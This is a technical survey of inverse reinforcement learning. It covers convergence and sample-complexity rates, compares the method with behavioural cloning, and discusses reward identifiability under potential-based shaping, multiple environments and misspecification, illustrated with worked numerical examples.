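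In each episode, the algorithm fits a Q-function to all past transitions, adds a bonus for unfamiliar state-action pairs, and follows the resulting soft Bellman policy. It then updates the reward using only that episode and the fixed set of demonstrations. For fixed penalties, the gap in the penalised game shrinks at a rate of 1/K + 1/N, up to logarithmic factors. Comparable results without penalties have worst-case rates of 1/√K and 1/√N.

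The faster rate comes from the curvature of the penalties. With an entropy-like penalty, the learner's loss from a small error in Q grows only with the square of the error. If the error in episode k is typically about 1/√k, the errors average about 0.02 over 10,000 episodes, but their squares average about 0.001. The squared reward penalty has the same effect for the reward player.

The proof requires a function class for Q that contains the result of every Bellman update the algorithm might make (Bellman completeness). It also requires a bounded eluder dimension, which roughly counts how often a function that fits the old data can still predict new data poorly. Even then, the bound on the number of episodes grows with the fifth power of the horizon, so doubling the length of an episode multiplies the bound by 32.

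Zhou and colleagues caution that the rate does not hold for the game without penalties. A penalty biases the solution by an amount proportional to its size, so to come within ε of the unpenalised solution, a learner must make τ and α of order ε. The bounds on episodes and demonstrations contain 1/(τε) and 1/(αε), which then both become 1/ε². The fast rate therefore applies when the goal is the entropy-regularised solution itself, as in MCE-IRL, but most of the gain is lost when only the demonstrator's reward matters.

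### Language models

Researchers have also applied the alternation between reward and policy to language models. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one), which fully determines the next state. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) learns a reward model together with the fine-tuned language model, using the maximum-likelihood formulation of Zeng and colleagues. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) uses the same formulation with a Kullback–Leibler penalty in the policy problem. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) alternates between a reward that separates demonstrations from the model's own text and a policy that imitates the demonstrations. The theorem of Zeng and colleagues gives such methods limited support, because it requires an exact Q-function for every possible text and guarantees only a stationary point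 when the reward is a neural network.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) connects this work to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the next token of each demonstration. Without discounting, and under standard assumptions about token-by-token generation, the fine-tuning objective is equivalent to IQ-Learn's, so the fine-tuned model implicitly contains a reward for each token. Fine-tuning has no separate reward for the policy to track, and its convergence is that of ordinary maximum-likelihood training of a neural network.

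## How many demonstrations does the learner need?

Gradient descent on n demonstrations converges to the weights λ̂ that fit them best, so the learner's error after k steps has two parts:

λₖ − λ* = (λₖ − λ̂) + (λ̂ − λ*)

More iterations remove λₖ − λ̂, the optimisation error. Only more demonstrations remove λ̂ − λ*, the sampling error.

In the one-state example, the demonstrator takes the first action with probability 0.8. Over n = 100 demonstrations, the observed fraction has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04. The curvature of the loss at λ* is 0.16, so the learned weight has a standard error of about 0.04/0.16 = 0.25. The target weight is 1.386, but a learner that sees 76 first actions converges to 1.153, and one that sees 84 converges to 1.658.

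With step size 1, the optimisation error is about 0.03 after 20 steps, and further steps gain almost nothing. With 10,000 demonstrations, the standard error of the weight is 0.025, and about 14 more steps reduce the optimisation error to a tenth of that. When gradient descent converges linearly, the useful number of iterations grows only logarithmically with the number of demonstrations n.

### The classical bound

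The standard argument bounds how far the average feature sum of n demonstrations can be from its expected value. Suppose that each of d features lies between 0 and 1, so its discounted sum along a demonstration lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). By Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages of independent bounded quantities, the chance that the average for one feature is off by t or more is at most

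2 exp(−2nt²(1 − γ)²)

The chance that this happens to any of the d features is at most d times as large. Setting that product equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = log(2d/δ) / (2t²(1 − γ)²)

If the true weights have length at most one, the error in value is at most the length of the error in the feature expectations. That length is at most ε/2 if every feature is within ε/(2√d) of its expected value. Substituting this for t gives

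n = 2d log(2d/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

which is the bound of Abbeel and Ng given earlier. The other half of ε is left over for the optimisation error.

The factor d comes from measuring the weights by their Euclidean length. If their absolute values sum to at most one, as Syed and Schapire assume, each feature's average only needs to be estimated to within ε/2, and d remains only inside the logarithm. With 64 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and 95% confidence, this reduces the number of demonstrations from about 100,000 to about 1,600.

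The horizon contributes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² to the number of demonstrations. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that number by 100 if ε stays the same, but leaves it unchanged if ε is a fixed fraction of the largest possible total. The bound in *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019) has no horizon factor. It applies to the average features of states drawn from the demonstrator's long-run distribution, instead of sums over whole demonstrations, and requires 2 log(2d/δ)/ε² such states.

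*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also solves these bounds for ε, which gives an error bound for a fixed set of demonstrations. Its grid-navigation experiments include a test with nine demonstrations. With that many demonstrations, 64 features and γ = 0.9, the formula with the factor d gives an error bound of 106, although two policies can differ in value by at most 80. Without the factor d, the bound is 13 and the largest possible difference is 10. Both bounds are therefore uninformative. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the feature sums, so it gives the same bound whether the demonstrator never varies or is completely erratic.

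### From 1/√n to 1/n

The classical bound on the error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of 1/n, but for different measures of error.

They call the problem min-max IRL because the learner chooses rewards to minimise the dual loss, which is itself a maximum over policies. They also prove the equivalence with maximum likelihood described earlier, which holds on average in any environment and on every sample in a deterministic one.

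With a finite sample of demonstrations, the learner replaces μ_E in the loss with the observed average μ̂_E. This adds −λ · Δ to the loss, where Δ = μ̂_E − μ_E. Because the added term is linear in λ, it shifts the gradient by a constant and leaves the curvature unchanged. The number of demonstrations needed depends on how far this shift moves the minimum.

If the weights have length at most B, the tilt changes the difference in loss between two weight vectors by at most 2B‖Δ‖. The expected loss at λ̂ is therefore at most 2B‖Δ‖ above its minimum, and this bound shrinks like 1/√n because Δ does. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that earlier results on IRL have this slow rate and also grow with the square of the horizon. They count among these results their own *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which bounds the sampling error for a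 bounded class of rewards.

That argument does not use the curvature of the loss. If the loss had the same curvature matrix C everywhere, the tilt would move its minimum by C⁻¹Δ and raise the expected loss by ½ Δ · C⁻¹Δ. This increase is quadratic in Δ, so it shrinks like 1/n.

The theorem makes this precise for a loss whose curvature varies. It assumes a finite horizon without discounting, rewards linear in bounded features, weights of length at most B, and n independent demonstrations. The states and actions may be continuous. Let C be the curvature at λ*, m > 0 the smallest curvature in any direction there, and F a bound on the length of the feature sum. For a large enough n, with probability at least 1 − δ,

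(λ̂ − λ*)ᵀ C (λ̂ − λ*) ≤ constant × [d* log(1/δ)/n + F² log²(1/δ)/(mn²)]

The left-hand side is the squared parameter error in the Hessian norm, which counts an error in a weight according to how much it affects behaviour. The excess Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trajectory distributions of the demonstrator and the learner obeys the same bound. (With a temperature β on the entropy, the bound on the divergence is divided by β.)

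The effective dimension d* is the trace of C⁻¹G, where G is the covariance matrix of the demonstrated feature sums. If the environment is deterministic and the demonstrator follows the soft Bellman policy for λ*, then G = C and d* is the number of weights. The leading term then contains neither the horizon nor the number of states. By classical statistics, for large n the squared parameter error averages d*/n and the excess loss averages d*/(2n).

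For the one-state example, where d* = 1, this gives:

| Demonstrations | Standard error of the probability | Standard error of λ | Squared error of λ, times curvature | Excess loss | Typical gap in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.111 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.055 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.125 | 0.0025 | 0.00125 | 0.028 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.025 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.0055 |

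The 1/n and 1/√n rates are compatible because the first describes the squared error and the second describes the error itself. Estimating the weight to within 0.025 therefore still takes 10,000 demonstrations under the theorem with the 1/n rate.

The gap in reward also shrinks at the slower rate. A learner that saw the first action 76 times in 100 earns 0.055 less reward than the demonstrator, but its choices have 0.051 more entropy. The total of reward and entropy is only 0.005 lower. The demonstrator's policy maximises this total, so a small change from that policy has only a second-order effect on the total, but it can have a first-order effect on reward alone.

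The faster fall in sampling error also makes more iterations worth running. To keep the optimisation error in the loss below a sampling error of order 1/n, a linearly convergent method needs on the order of log n iterations, and a method whose excess loss falls like 1/k after k iterations needs on the order of n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also describe a game between a reward player and a policy player whose loss falls like 1/√k, which would need on the order of n² iterations.

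### Curvature that cannot change abruptly

Proofs of a 1/n rate commonly assume that the curvature is at least some positive constant over the whole region of allowed weights. In the one-state example, if λ may lie anywhere between −10 and 10, the curvature falls as low as 0.000045. This is 3,500 times smaller than at λ*, so the resulting bound is 3,500 times too large.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid this by showing that the curvature cannot change abruptly. This property, called pseudo-self-concordance, means that the third derivative of the loss in any direction is at most a fixed multiple A of the second derivative. Moving λ by a distance s therefore multiplies the curvature by a factor between exp(−As) and exp(As). In the one-state example, A is 1, so the curvature within 0.25 of λ* must lie between 0.125 and 0.205. Its actual range is 0.136 to 0.184.

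This follows from the formula for the derivatives. The feature advantage of an action is how much its expected feature sum exceeds the average over the learner's possible actions in that state. Z is the sum of the feature advantages of the actions the learner takes along a trajectory. With a temperature of 1, the second derivative of the loss is the average of Z², and the third is the average of Z³. If Z is never larger than A, then Z³ is never larger than A times Z². A is at most 2F in a deterministic environment and at most 2TF in general, for a horizon of T steps.

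The tilt Δ shrinks like 1/√n, so for large enough n the lowest point of the tilted loss stays in a small region around λ*. The curvature in that region is within a factor of e of C, so the quadratic argument applies there with slightly worse constants, and the proof does not depend on the curvature far from λ*.

"Large enough" means that n must exceed a multiple of A²d*/m or AF/m, whichever is larger. With the constants in the proof and 95% confidence, the one-state example needs about 350 demonstrations. The theorem then guarantees that the weight is within 1.0 of its target, while in practice it is within 0.26 for 95% of samples. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the error scales than for choosing n. A second version holds for every n, but its bound on the divergence is larger by a factor of at most 1 + 2AB. For weights between −10 and 10, that factor is 21, far smaller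 than 3,500.

Unlike the policy guarantee of Renard and colleagues, the theorem also does not require the demonstrations to visit every state regularly. Suppose the two-action choice comes up in only one episode in a hundred. A maximum likelihood learner then needs 100 times as many demonstrations to estimate the weight equally well, because most of them contain no information about it. But a wrong weight also matters in only one episode in a hundred, so the average excess loss is still about 1/(2n) for large n. The Hessian norm accounts for this. Coverage still affects the sample size at which the theorem starts to apply. That sample size grows like 1/m and here becomes at least a hundred times larger.

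### Random environments need more demonstrations

In a random environment, luck increases G but not C, so the effective dimension exceeds the number of weights.

In the gambling problem with λ* = 0, G is 0.1875 and C is 0.0625, so d* = 3 even though there is only one weight. After 100 demonstrations, the weight estimated by feature matching has a standard error of 0.69. Maximum likelihood removes the effect of luck and has an effective dimension of 1 here, which gives a standard error of 0.40. Feature matching needs three times as many demonstrations to be equally accurate.

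The maximum likelihood loss is not convex here, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm for entropy-regularised IRL is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable in random environments, even with a small number of states.

### When no weights fit the demonstrator

The theorem still holds if no reward in the class explains the demonstrations. In that case, λ* denotes the allowed weights with the lowest expected loss. The learner's divergence from the demonstrator is at most the divergence at λ* plus a sampling term of order 1/n, and more demonstrations shrink only the sampling term.

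For example, suppose the demonstrator takes the first action 90% of the time on sunny days and 70% on rainy days, and both are equally common. The learner's only feature does not record the weather, so its best weight gives the first action a probability of 80% every day. The average divergence from the demonstrator is then 0.032. The sampling term averages 1/(2n), which is smaller than 0.032 after 16 demonstrations. From then on, adding a feature for the weather would help more than any number of further demonstrations.

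In the extreme case where the demonstrator always takes the first action and the weight may not exceed 3, both λ̂ and λ* equal 3 after a single demonstration. The sampling error is then zero, but the divergence stays at 0.049.

With continuous actions, a deterministic demonstrator has infinite divergence from every soft policy, so the bound on the divergence is vacuous, but the bound on the weights still applies. Misspecification also affects d*, which can be as large as F²/m.

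### A lower bound for every method

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that no estimator can beat the 1/n rate for the squared parameter error, even when the true weights are known in advance to be very close to some λ₀. This holds for any λ₀ at which the curvature is positive in every direction. For all large enough n, every estimator has a squared error in the Hessian norm of at least cd/n, with probability at least one half, for some true weights near λ₀. Here d is the number of weights, c is a positive constant, and the temperature is 1.

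The proof places at least 8ᵈ candidate weight vectors near λ₀, at distances of order √(d/n) from each other. The n demonstrations carry too little information to tell which candidate produced them, so any rule for picking one is wrong more than half the time. If an estimator were accurate enough, picking the candidate closest to its estimate would usually be right, so no estimator can be that accurate.

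In a deterministic environment with a demonstrator who fits the model, the upper and lower bounds depend on n and d in the same way, up to logarithmic factors, but their constants are far apart. The constant c in the proof is about 0.00014, while the average squared error in the one-state example is 1/n. In random environments, the rates in the two bounds also depend differently on the problem, because d* can be larger than d.

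The lower bound assumes that the demonstrator generates each demonstration independently by following its policy, so it does not apply when a teacher chooses the demonstrations.

### Comparison with copying the actions

Behavioural cloning needs neither the transition probabilities nor a planner. Maximum-likelihood behavioural cloning is a special case of min-max IRL. If the reward for action a in state s is log π(a | s), then exp Q sums to one over actions at the last step, so V is zero there and, by the same argument, at every earlier step. The soft Bellman policy is therefore π itself. Since V is zero everywhere, it doesn't depend on which state comes next, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the two methods agree on every sample, even in random environments.

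Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this form of behavioural cloning also has a 1/n rate. They measure the distance between trajectory distributions p and q by the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√p − √q)², which is about half the Kullback–Leibler divergence when p and q are close. If the learner chooses among N policies and one of them is the demonstrator's, this distance is at most 2 log(N/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ.

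For a deterministic demonstrator, the value gap also falls like 1/n and is at most 8R log(2N/δ)/n, where R is the range of the total reward. Older analyses had an additional factor for episode length, to account for one mistake leading the learner to unfamiliar states, where it makes more. Foster and colleagues instead count the trajectories on which the learner would disagree with the demonstrator at least once. Until the first disagreement, both visit the same states, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. Each trajectory with a disagreement reduces the total reward by at most R, however many mistakes follow.

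This removes the extra factor only if the learner uses the same parameters at every time step. With a separate policy for each step, log N grows with episode length. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the normalised loss did not grow with episode length, and in the game it fell slightly.

Foster and colleagues show that when the demonstrator randomises, the value gap generally falls only at the rate σ/√n, where σ² measures how much the demonstrator's reward varies because of its own choices. In the one-state example σ is 0.55, so σ/√n is 0.055 at n = 100, which matches the reward gap in the table. Both results have lower bounds that hold even for a learner who can ask the demonstrator what to do in any state it reaches.

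In a deterministic environment, IRL with d reward weights has a rate of about d/n. Behavioural cloning has the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, when the policy has d parameters and is proportional to the exponential of a linear function of features. Knowing the transition probabilities therefore does not improve the rate by itself. The method with the smaller model needs fewer demonstrations. On a 128-by-128 grid with four actions, the logarithm of the number of deterministic policies is about 22,700, whereas a reward with 64 features has 64 weights. But behavioural cloning needs fewer demonstrations if a simple policy fits the demonstrator and no simple reward does.

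IRL has another advantage when the only goal is a good value and the true reward belongs to the learner's class. The value gap then depends on how well the demonstrations estimate the feature expectations, plus a bias from the entropy bonus that shrinks as the temperature falls. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of 1/√n for the gap, using the variance of the feature sums instead of the range used in the classical bound. The learner does not have to reproduce the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories, so the bound can be useful even when no reward in the class reproduces that distribution.

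Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour contrast this with a 2025 result by Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie on continuous actions, in which the worst-case error of behavioural cloning and similar methods grows exponentially with episode length. IRL avoids this exponential growth because it plans with the actual transition probabilities. The comparison assumes that the learner knows those probabilities and can plan with them, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report no experiments.

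## Does convergence recover the true reward?

With enough iterations and demonstrations, the learner's policy converges to that of a soft-optimal demonstrator, but its reward usually does not converge to the demonstrator's. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed this on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and five actions. They gave the learner the exact policy and transition probabilities, so there was no sampling error, and fitted a reward from six random starting points. The learned policy differed from the demonstrator's by on the order of 0.0001, but the learned reward was wrong.

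### Rewards that produce the same policy

Take any reward r with its soft values Q and V, choose any function g of the state, and define a new reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + g(s) − γ E[g(s′) | s, a]

The new soft values are Q + g(s) and V + g(s). Substituting V + g into the equation for Q adds γE[g(s′)], which cancels the matching term in r̃ and leaves Q(s, a) + g(s). The log-sum-exp of these values over actions is V(s) + g(s). The policy is exp(Q − V), so g cancels. The added term is called potential-based shaping, and Cao and colleagues trace it to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, who used it to change rewards without changing the optimal policy.

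For a soft Bellman policy in a fixed environment, no other change of reward has this property. Rearranging the soft Bellman equations gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′) | s, a]

Cao and colleagues prove that for every function V of the state, there is a reward for which π is soft-optimal and V is the value function. The policy therefore determines the reward up to one free number per state. In their experiment, the reward has 50 entries and the policy provides 40 independent numbers, so 10 remain free. Setting V to zero gives r = log π, which explains any behaviour as a preference for the actions themselves.

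Suppose an agent is in room X or room Y and presses one of two buttons. From either room, the left button leads to X and the right button to Y. The true reward is 1 for every step that starts in Y, and γ = 0.9. Both rooms offer the same choices, so V(Y) = V(X) + 1. The right button is worth 0.9 more than the left, so the agent presses it with probability σ(0.9) = 0.711.

Shaping with g(X) = 0 and g(Y) = −1 turns this into a reward of 0.9 for pressing the right button. With g(Y) = −10, the agent gets 9 for moving from X to Y and −9 for moving back. The last three columns give the probability that an agent with each reward goes to Y, first in the original environment, then with a different discount factor, then with the buttons swapped so that the left one leads to Y:

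| Reward | X, left | X, right | Y, left | Y, right | Original | γ = 0.5 | Buttons swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: being in Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.711 | 0.622 | 0.711 |
| Pressing right | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.289 |
| Moving between rooms | 0 | 9 | −9 | 0 | 0.711 | 0.989 | below 0.001 |
| Gradient descent from zero | −0.472 | 0.025 | −0.025 | 0.472 | 0.711 | 0.673 | 0.476 |

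All four rewards fit the demonstrator's behavior perfectly. But after the buttons change places, an agent with the third reward almost never goes to Y, the only room the demonstrator values.

MCE-IRL finds the fourth reward if it has one weight per state-action pair and all weights start at zero. The shaping terms are the directions in which the loss is flat, so exact gradient descent never moves along them. The starting weights therefore determine which compatible reward the learner reaches. From zero, the weights converge to the compatible reward with the smallest sum of squares, which is not a reward that anyone had.

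The failure with the swapped buttons comes partly from writing the reward as a function of state and action, which builds the old transition probabilities into the term E[g(s′) | s, a]. If the third reward were attached to the move itself, so that arriving in Y from X gives a reward of 9 whichever button caused it, the agent would still go to Y 71.1% of the time after the swap. This reward would still fail at γ = 0.5, because the shaping term also contains the old discount factor.

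### Features can remove the ambiguity

If the reward is a linear combination of features, the observed policy determines the weights when no nonzero combination of those features equals a shaping term. If some combination equals a constant reward, the weights are determined only up to that constant, which never affects behaviour when the horizon is infinite. In the two-room example, a single feature for being in Y meets this condition. If its weight is λ, the right button is worth 0.9λ more than the left, and the observed policy gives λ = 1.

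Adding a second feature, for pressing the right button, brings the ambiguity back. The difference between the buttons becomes 0.9λ₁ + λ₂, and the policy determines only this sum. A designer who adds the feature as a precaution can no longer tell whether the agent likes the room or the button.

A common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that a single policy then identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if, for every non-constant function of the next state, there is some state where the choice of action changes the function's expected value. When transitions are deterministic, this means that a chain of links must connect every pair of states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. A world that alternates between day states and night states violates this condition, because no state can lead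 to both a day state and a night state in one step. In that world, adding c to the reward of every day state and subtracting c/γ from the reward of every night state leaves all choices unchanged.

Not every policy fits a state-only reward, so this assumption can be partly tested. But a perfect fit doesn't confirm it. If the true reward in the two-room example were for moving between rooms, a state-only reward would still fit perfectly, and the learner would wrongly infer that the agent is rewarded for being in Y.

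### Observing the same preferences in two environments

A second environment, or a second discount factor, has its own set of shaping terms. A reward that fits both demonstrators can differ from the true reward only by a term that belongs to both sets. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second gives the same result.

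Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γ₁ E₁[w(s′) | s, a] = v(s) − γ₂ E₂[v(s′) | s, a] for all s and a

forces w or v to be constant. Two soft-optimal demonstrators with the same reward then determine it up to a constant. In their experiment, adding the demonstrator's policy at γ = 0.25 to the original one at γ = 0.95 was enough to recover the true reward, apart from a constant and some numerical error. In problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, two different discount factors always suffice.

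How different the environments are also matters. Suppose that, in the two-room example, the learner knows the policy at γ = 0.9 exactly and wants to tell the true reward from the one for moving between rooms. At γ = 0.5, the agent goes to Y 62% and 99% of the time under these two rewards, so a few dozen choices are enough to distinguish them. At γ = 0.89, the figures are 70.9% and 72.9%, and even after 2,000 choices the standard error is half the gap. Cao and colleagues warn that the linear equations need to be well conditioned in practice, because estimates of the policies and transitions always contain some error.

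Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned the definition into a computable test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action, the test places the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ are the action's transition matrices in the two environments. It then stacks the results for all actions. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. The matrix has 2n columns, one for each unknown value in each environment, and the required rank is one less because the constant remains undetermined.

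A 10-by-10 grid passed the test when the demonstrators faced different amounts of random slipping, and also when only their discount factors differed. When only the discount factor changes, the condition is the same as the one for identifying a state-only reward from a single policy. A second discount factor can therefore replace the assumption that the reward ignores actions, but the actions must be just as varied.

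Some rewards can't be identified no matter how many demonstrators the learner observes. If the state includes the weather and no action affects it, a demonstrator's liking for sunshine never influences their choices. Rolland and colleagues prove the general result for what they call exogenous variables, whose evolution depends only on their own past values. Such variables are common in economics, where a firm can't control demand or the stock market.

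The analyst may also be able to choose the environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Amin and Singh, considers a learner that can observe the agent in any environment the learner chooses. With d states, the learner identifies the reward to accuracy ε after observing the agent in on the order of log(d/ε) environments. The agent is optimal in the ordinary sense, so both the scale of the reward and the constant remain unknown.

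### Enough information for a new environment

A learner that only needs to act well in one particular new environment doesn't need to recover the whole reward, as long as every reward compatible with the demonstrations gives the same policy there. Rolland and colleagues show that this holds exactly when observing a demonstrator in the new environment would teach the learner nothing more about the reward. This condition can also be checked by comparing the ranks of two matrices, which requires the new environment's transition probabilities but no demonstrations from it.

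They tested the condition on a grid where wind pushes the agent. The wind is exogenous, so the reward is unidentifiable. But after four demonstrators with different wind distributions, adding more gave no new information, and the learned reward produced the right policy under a new wind distribution. They conjecture that the number of demonstrators needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

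The second example is a model of a firm that invests under random productivity shocks. Its matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. Two demonstrators, with shock sizes of 0.02 and 0.04, were still enough to predict a third demonstrator with shock size 0.6. Restricting the reward to a combination of three known features (sales, remaining capital and investment) identified it exactly.

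### Finite horizons

A demonstrator with a finite horizon can reveal more about its reward than one with an infinite horizon. Near the end, few steps remain, so its choices reflect immediate rewards more directly. Suppose the agent in the two-room example starts in X and has only two steps, with nothing of value afterwards. At the first step, the true reward and the reward for moving between rooms both predict the right button with probability 0.711. At the second step, the probability is 0.5 under the true reward and 0.9999 under the reward for moving.

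*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and colleagues, 2021) proved an identification result of this kind. As Cao and colleagues describe it, the result covers soft-optimal demonstrators in deterministic environments with a finite horizon, a reward that doesn't change over time and no reward at the end. It requires a transition graph in which the agent can reach every state from the starting state in the same number of steps, and in which its possible paths differ enough in how often they visit each state.

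Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions and to any known final reward. In a deterministic environment, it is enough that the starting state has an action that leads back to that state, that every state is reachable within d steps, and that the horizon is at least d + 1. Two loops through the starting state can replace that action if their lengths, R and R′, have no common factor. The sufficient horizon is then d + RR′, which is d + 6 for loops of lengths 2 and 3.

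These conditions identify the reward up to a constant from a single environment, without restricting it to a function of features or of states. But the learner has to know the demonstrator's horizon and the policy at each time step, and therefore needs many complete episodes. A reward that rises as the deadline approaches would violate the assumption that the reward stays the same over time.

### Choosing one reward by convention

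If the data leave many rewards compatible with the policy, a statistician can still pick one by a fixed rule and ask how quickly an estimate approaches it. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, do this with least squares. With temperature τ on the entropy, the compatible rewards are

R_f(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + f(s) − γ E[f(s′) | s, a]

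for any function f of the state. Their canonical reward is the R_f with the smallest mean square, where the mean weights each state-action pair by how often the demonstrator visits it in the long run.

The squared length of the reward has exactly one minimum over functions f, because two different functions always produce different rewards. Averaging f over next states cannot increase its root mean square under the long-run distribution, so the root mean square of f − γE[f(s′)] is at least 1 − γ times that of f. The method starts with τ log π and subtracts its projection onto the space of shaping terms.

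The estimator has two steps. It first fits a policy to a single trajectory of N steps by penalised maximum likelihood:

π̂ = the policy in the class that minimises −(1/N) Σ log π(aₙ | sₙ) + penalty(π)

The first step is behavioural cloning with an optional penalty for complexity. The second step removes the shaping part of τ log π̂. Removing a component can't lengthen a vector, so the error in the reward is no larger than the error in τ log π̂. If the transition probabilities are known, solving for the reward therefore doesn't amplify the policy error, even when γ is close to 1.

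The first theorem assumes that every policy in the class gives each action a probability of at least α, and that the demonstrator's trajectory forgets its starting point at a geometric rate, with mixing time t. If D measures the size of the policy class, then with high probability the squared reward error is at most of order

τ² log(1/α) × [approximation error + D log(1/α) log(N) t/N]

apart from smaller terms. The approximation error measures how far the best policy in the class is from the demonstrator's, including its penalty. When the class contains the demonstrator's policy and there is no penalty, the squared error falls like 1/N up to logarithmic factors. The factor t appears because successive steps of one trajectory are not independent.

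The second theorem drops the fixed class and assumes only that the soft Q-function is smooth. Suppose the state has d continuous coordinates and Q has b bounded derivatives. With a neural network whose size grows with N, the squared reward error falls like

(1/N)^(2b/(2b + d))

up to logarithmic factors. For b = 2, reducing the error itself tenfold takes 316 times as much data with one coordinate, 1,000 times with two and 10 million times with ten. With a fixed class that contains the demonstrator's policy, it takes about 100 times as much.

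Belomestny and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same power of N. It applies to rewards with a known, fixed shaping function f rather than to the canonical reward itself. Since the bound holds even for an estimator given the correct f, it shows that the slow rate comes from estimating the policy.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the estimator approximates them with p basis functions and solves for the reward with a two-timescale algorithm on a second trajectory. The error bound has four parts: the policy error, an approximation error of order p^(−b/d), a term that multiplies the policy error by 1/(1 − γ)⁴, and an optimisation error of order 1/√N. The multiplier is 10,000 at γ = 0.9 and 100 million at γ = 0.99. The approximation error vanishes only if p grows, but other constants depend on p in ways the theorem does not fully specify, so the theorem gives no overall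 rate in N.

All these rates describe convergence to a reward that the statistician chose. In the two-room example, the canonical reward is −0.672 and −0.174 for the left and right buttons in X, and −0.224 and 0.273 in Y. It equals the reward that gradient descent found from zero, minus 0.199 everywhere. Under either reward, the agent goes to Y only 47.6% of the time once the buttons change places. The true reward is the same for both buttons in X, but the canonical reward is 0.497 higher for the right button. If the same agent discounted by 0.5 instead of 0.9, this difference would be 0.4. The convention can therefore assign different rewards to two agents who want the same thing.

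Belomestny and colleagues state that the least-squares step selects one compatible reward but does not remove the ambiguity. They also describe a variant that uses outside knowledge by choosing the compatible reward closest to a given set of features. With a feature for being in Y, that variant would recover the true reward in the example, but only because someone chose that feature.

### When the demonstrator doesn't fit the model

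The identification theorems assume that the demonstrator is soft-optimal, with a known discount factor and temperature. When no reward in the class reproduces the behaviour, MCE-IRL converges to the closest fit, and the poor fit may be a sign that the model is wrong. The harder case is a wrong model that fits perfectly. With one weight per state-action pair, a perfect fit is always possible, because every policy that gives each action positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward. Skalse and Abate study this problem, called misspecification, together with the ambiguity of the reward.

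Some misspecification does little harm. If the demonstrator's temperature is 0.5 and the learner assumes 1, the learner recovers twice the true reward, up to shaping. An agent that maximises this reward still acts optimally under the true one.

A wrong discount factor can cause larger errors. Suppose a person values a snack at 1 and a meal at 4, discounts by 0.5 per step, and chooses between the snack now and the meal in three steps. The meal is then worth 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5, so the person takes the snack with probability σ(1 − 0.5) = 0.62. The learner correctly infers from other choices, between the snack and nothing, that the snack is worth 1, but it assumes a discount factor of 0.9. To match the 62%, it must set the value of the meal to 0.5/0.9³ = 0.69. These values fit the choices perfectly but wrongly rank the snack above the meal. If both were available immediately, the learner would predict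 that the person takes the snack 58% of the time, while the true probability is 5%.

Errors that don't depend on the stakes cause a different problem. Suppose someone picks the better of two options 90% of the time, whether it is better by 1 or by 100. The learner assumes the person is soft-optimal and would make far fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so it assigns both differences the same value, ln 9 ≈ 2.2. It predicts the behaviour correctly as long as the two choices come up separately. But the learner is indifferent between gaining 1 and gaining 100 in a new environment where gaining one means giving up the other.

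Rolland and colleagues extend their results from entropy to any strongly convex regulariser, which allows other patterns of mistakes. They leave open whether this added flexibility describes people better, and the analyst still has to know which regulariser applies.

In both examples, the harm appears only in a new environment, which is where a learned reward is supposed to be better than a copied policy. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's critique of policy forecasting. Lucas argued that people change how they make decisions when the rules they live under change, so a model of past decisions can't predict the effect of a reform. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a tax on financial transactions, whose impact depends on investors' preferences for trading.

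Data from two environments can expose some wrong models, because a single reward has to explain both policies. With 10 states and five actions, the two policies supply 80 independent numbers, each of which gives an equation for the reward. The reward has 49 unknowns apart from the constant, which leaves 31 equations to test the model. If no reward satisfies all 80, some assumption is false. The test can still miss errors. In the two-room example, an agent that discounts by 0.5 goes to Y 62% of the time both before and after the buttons change places. A learner that assumes 0.9 can explain both policies exactly by setting the reward for being in Y to 0.556 instead of 1.

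## How fast can a teacher who knows the learner bring it to the target?

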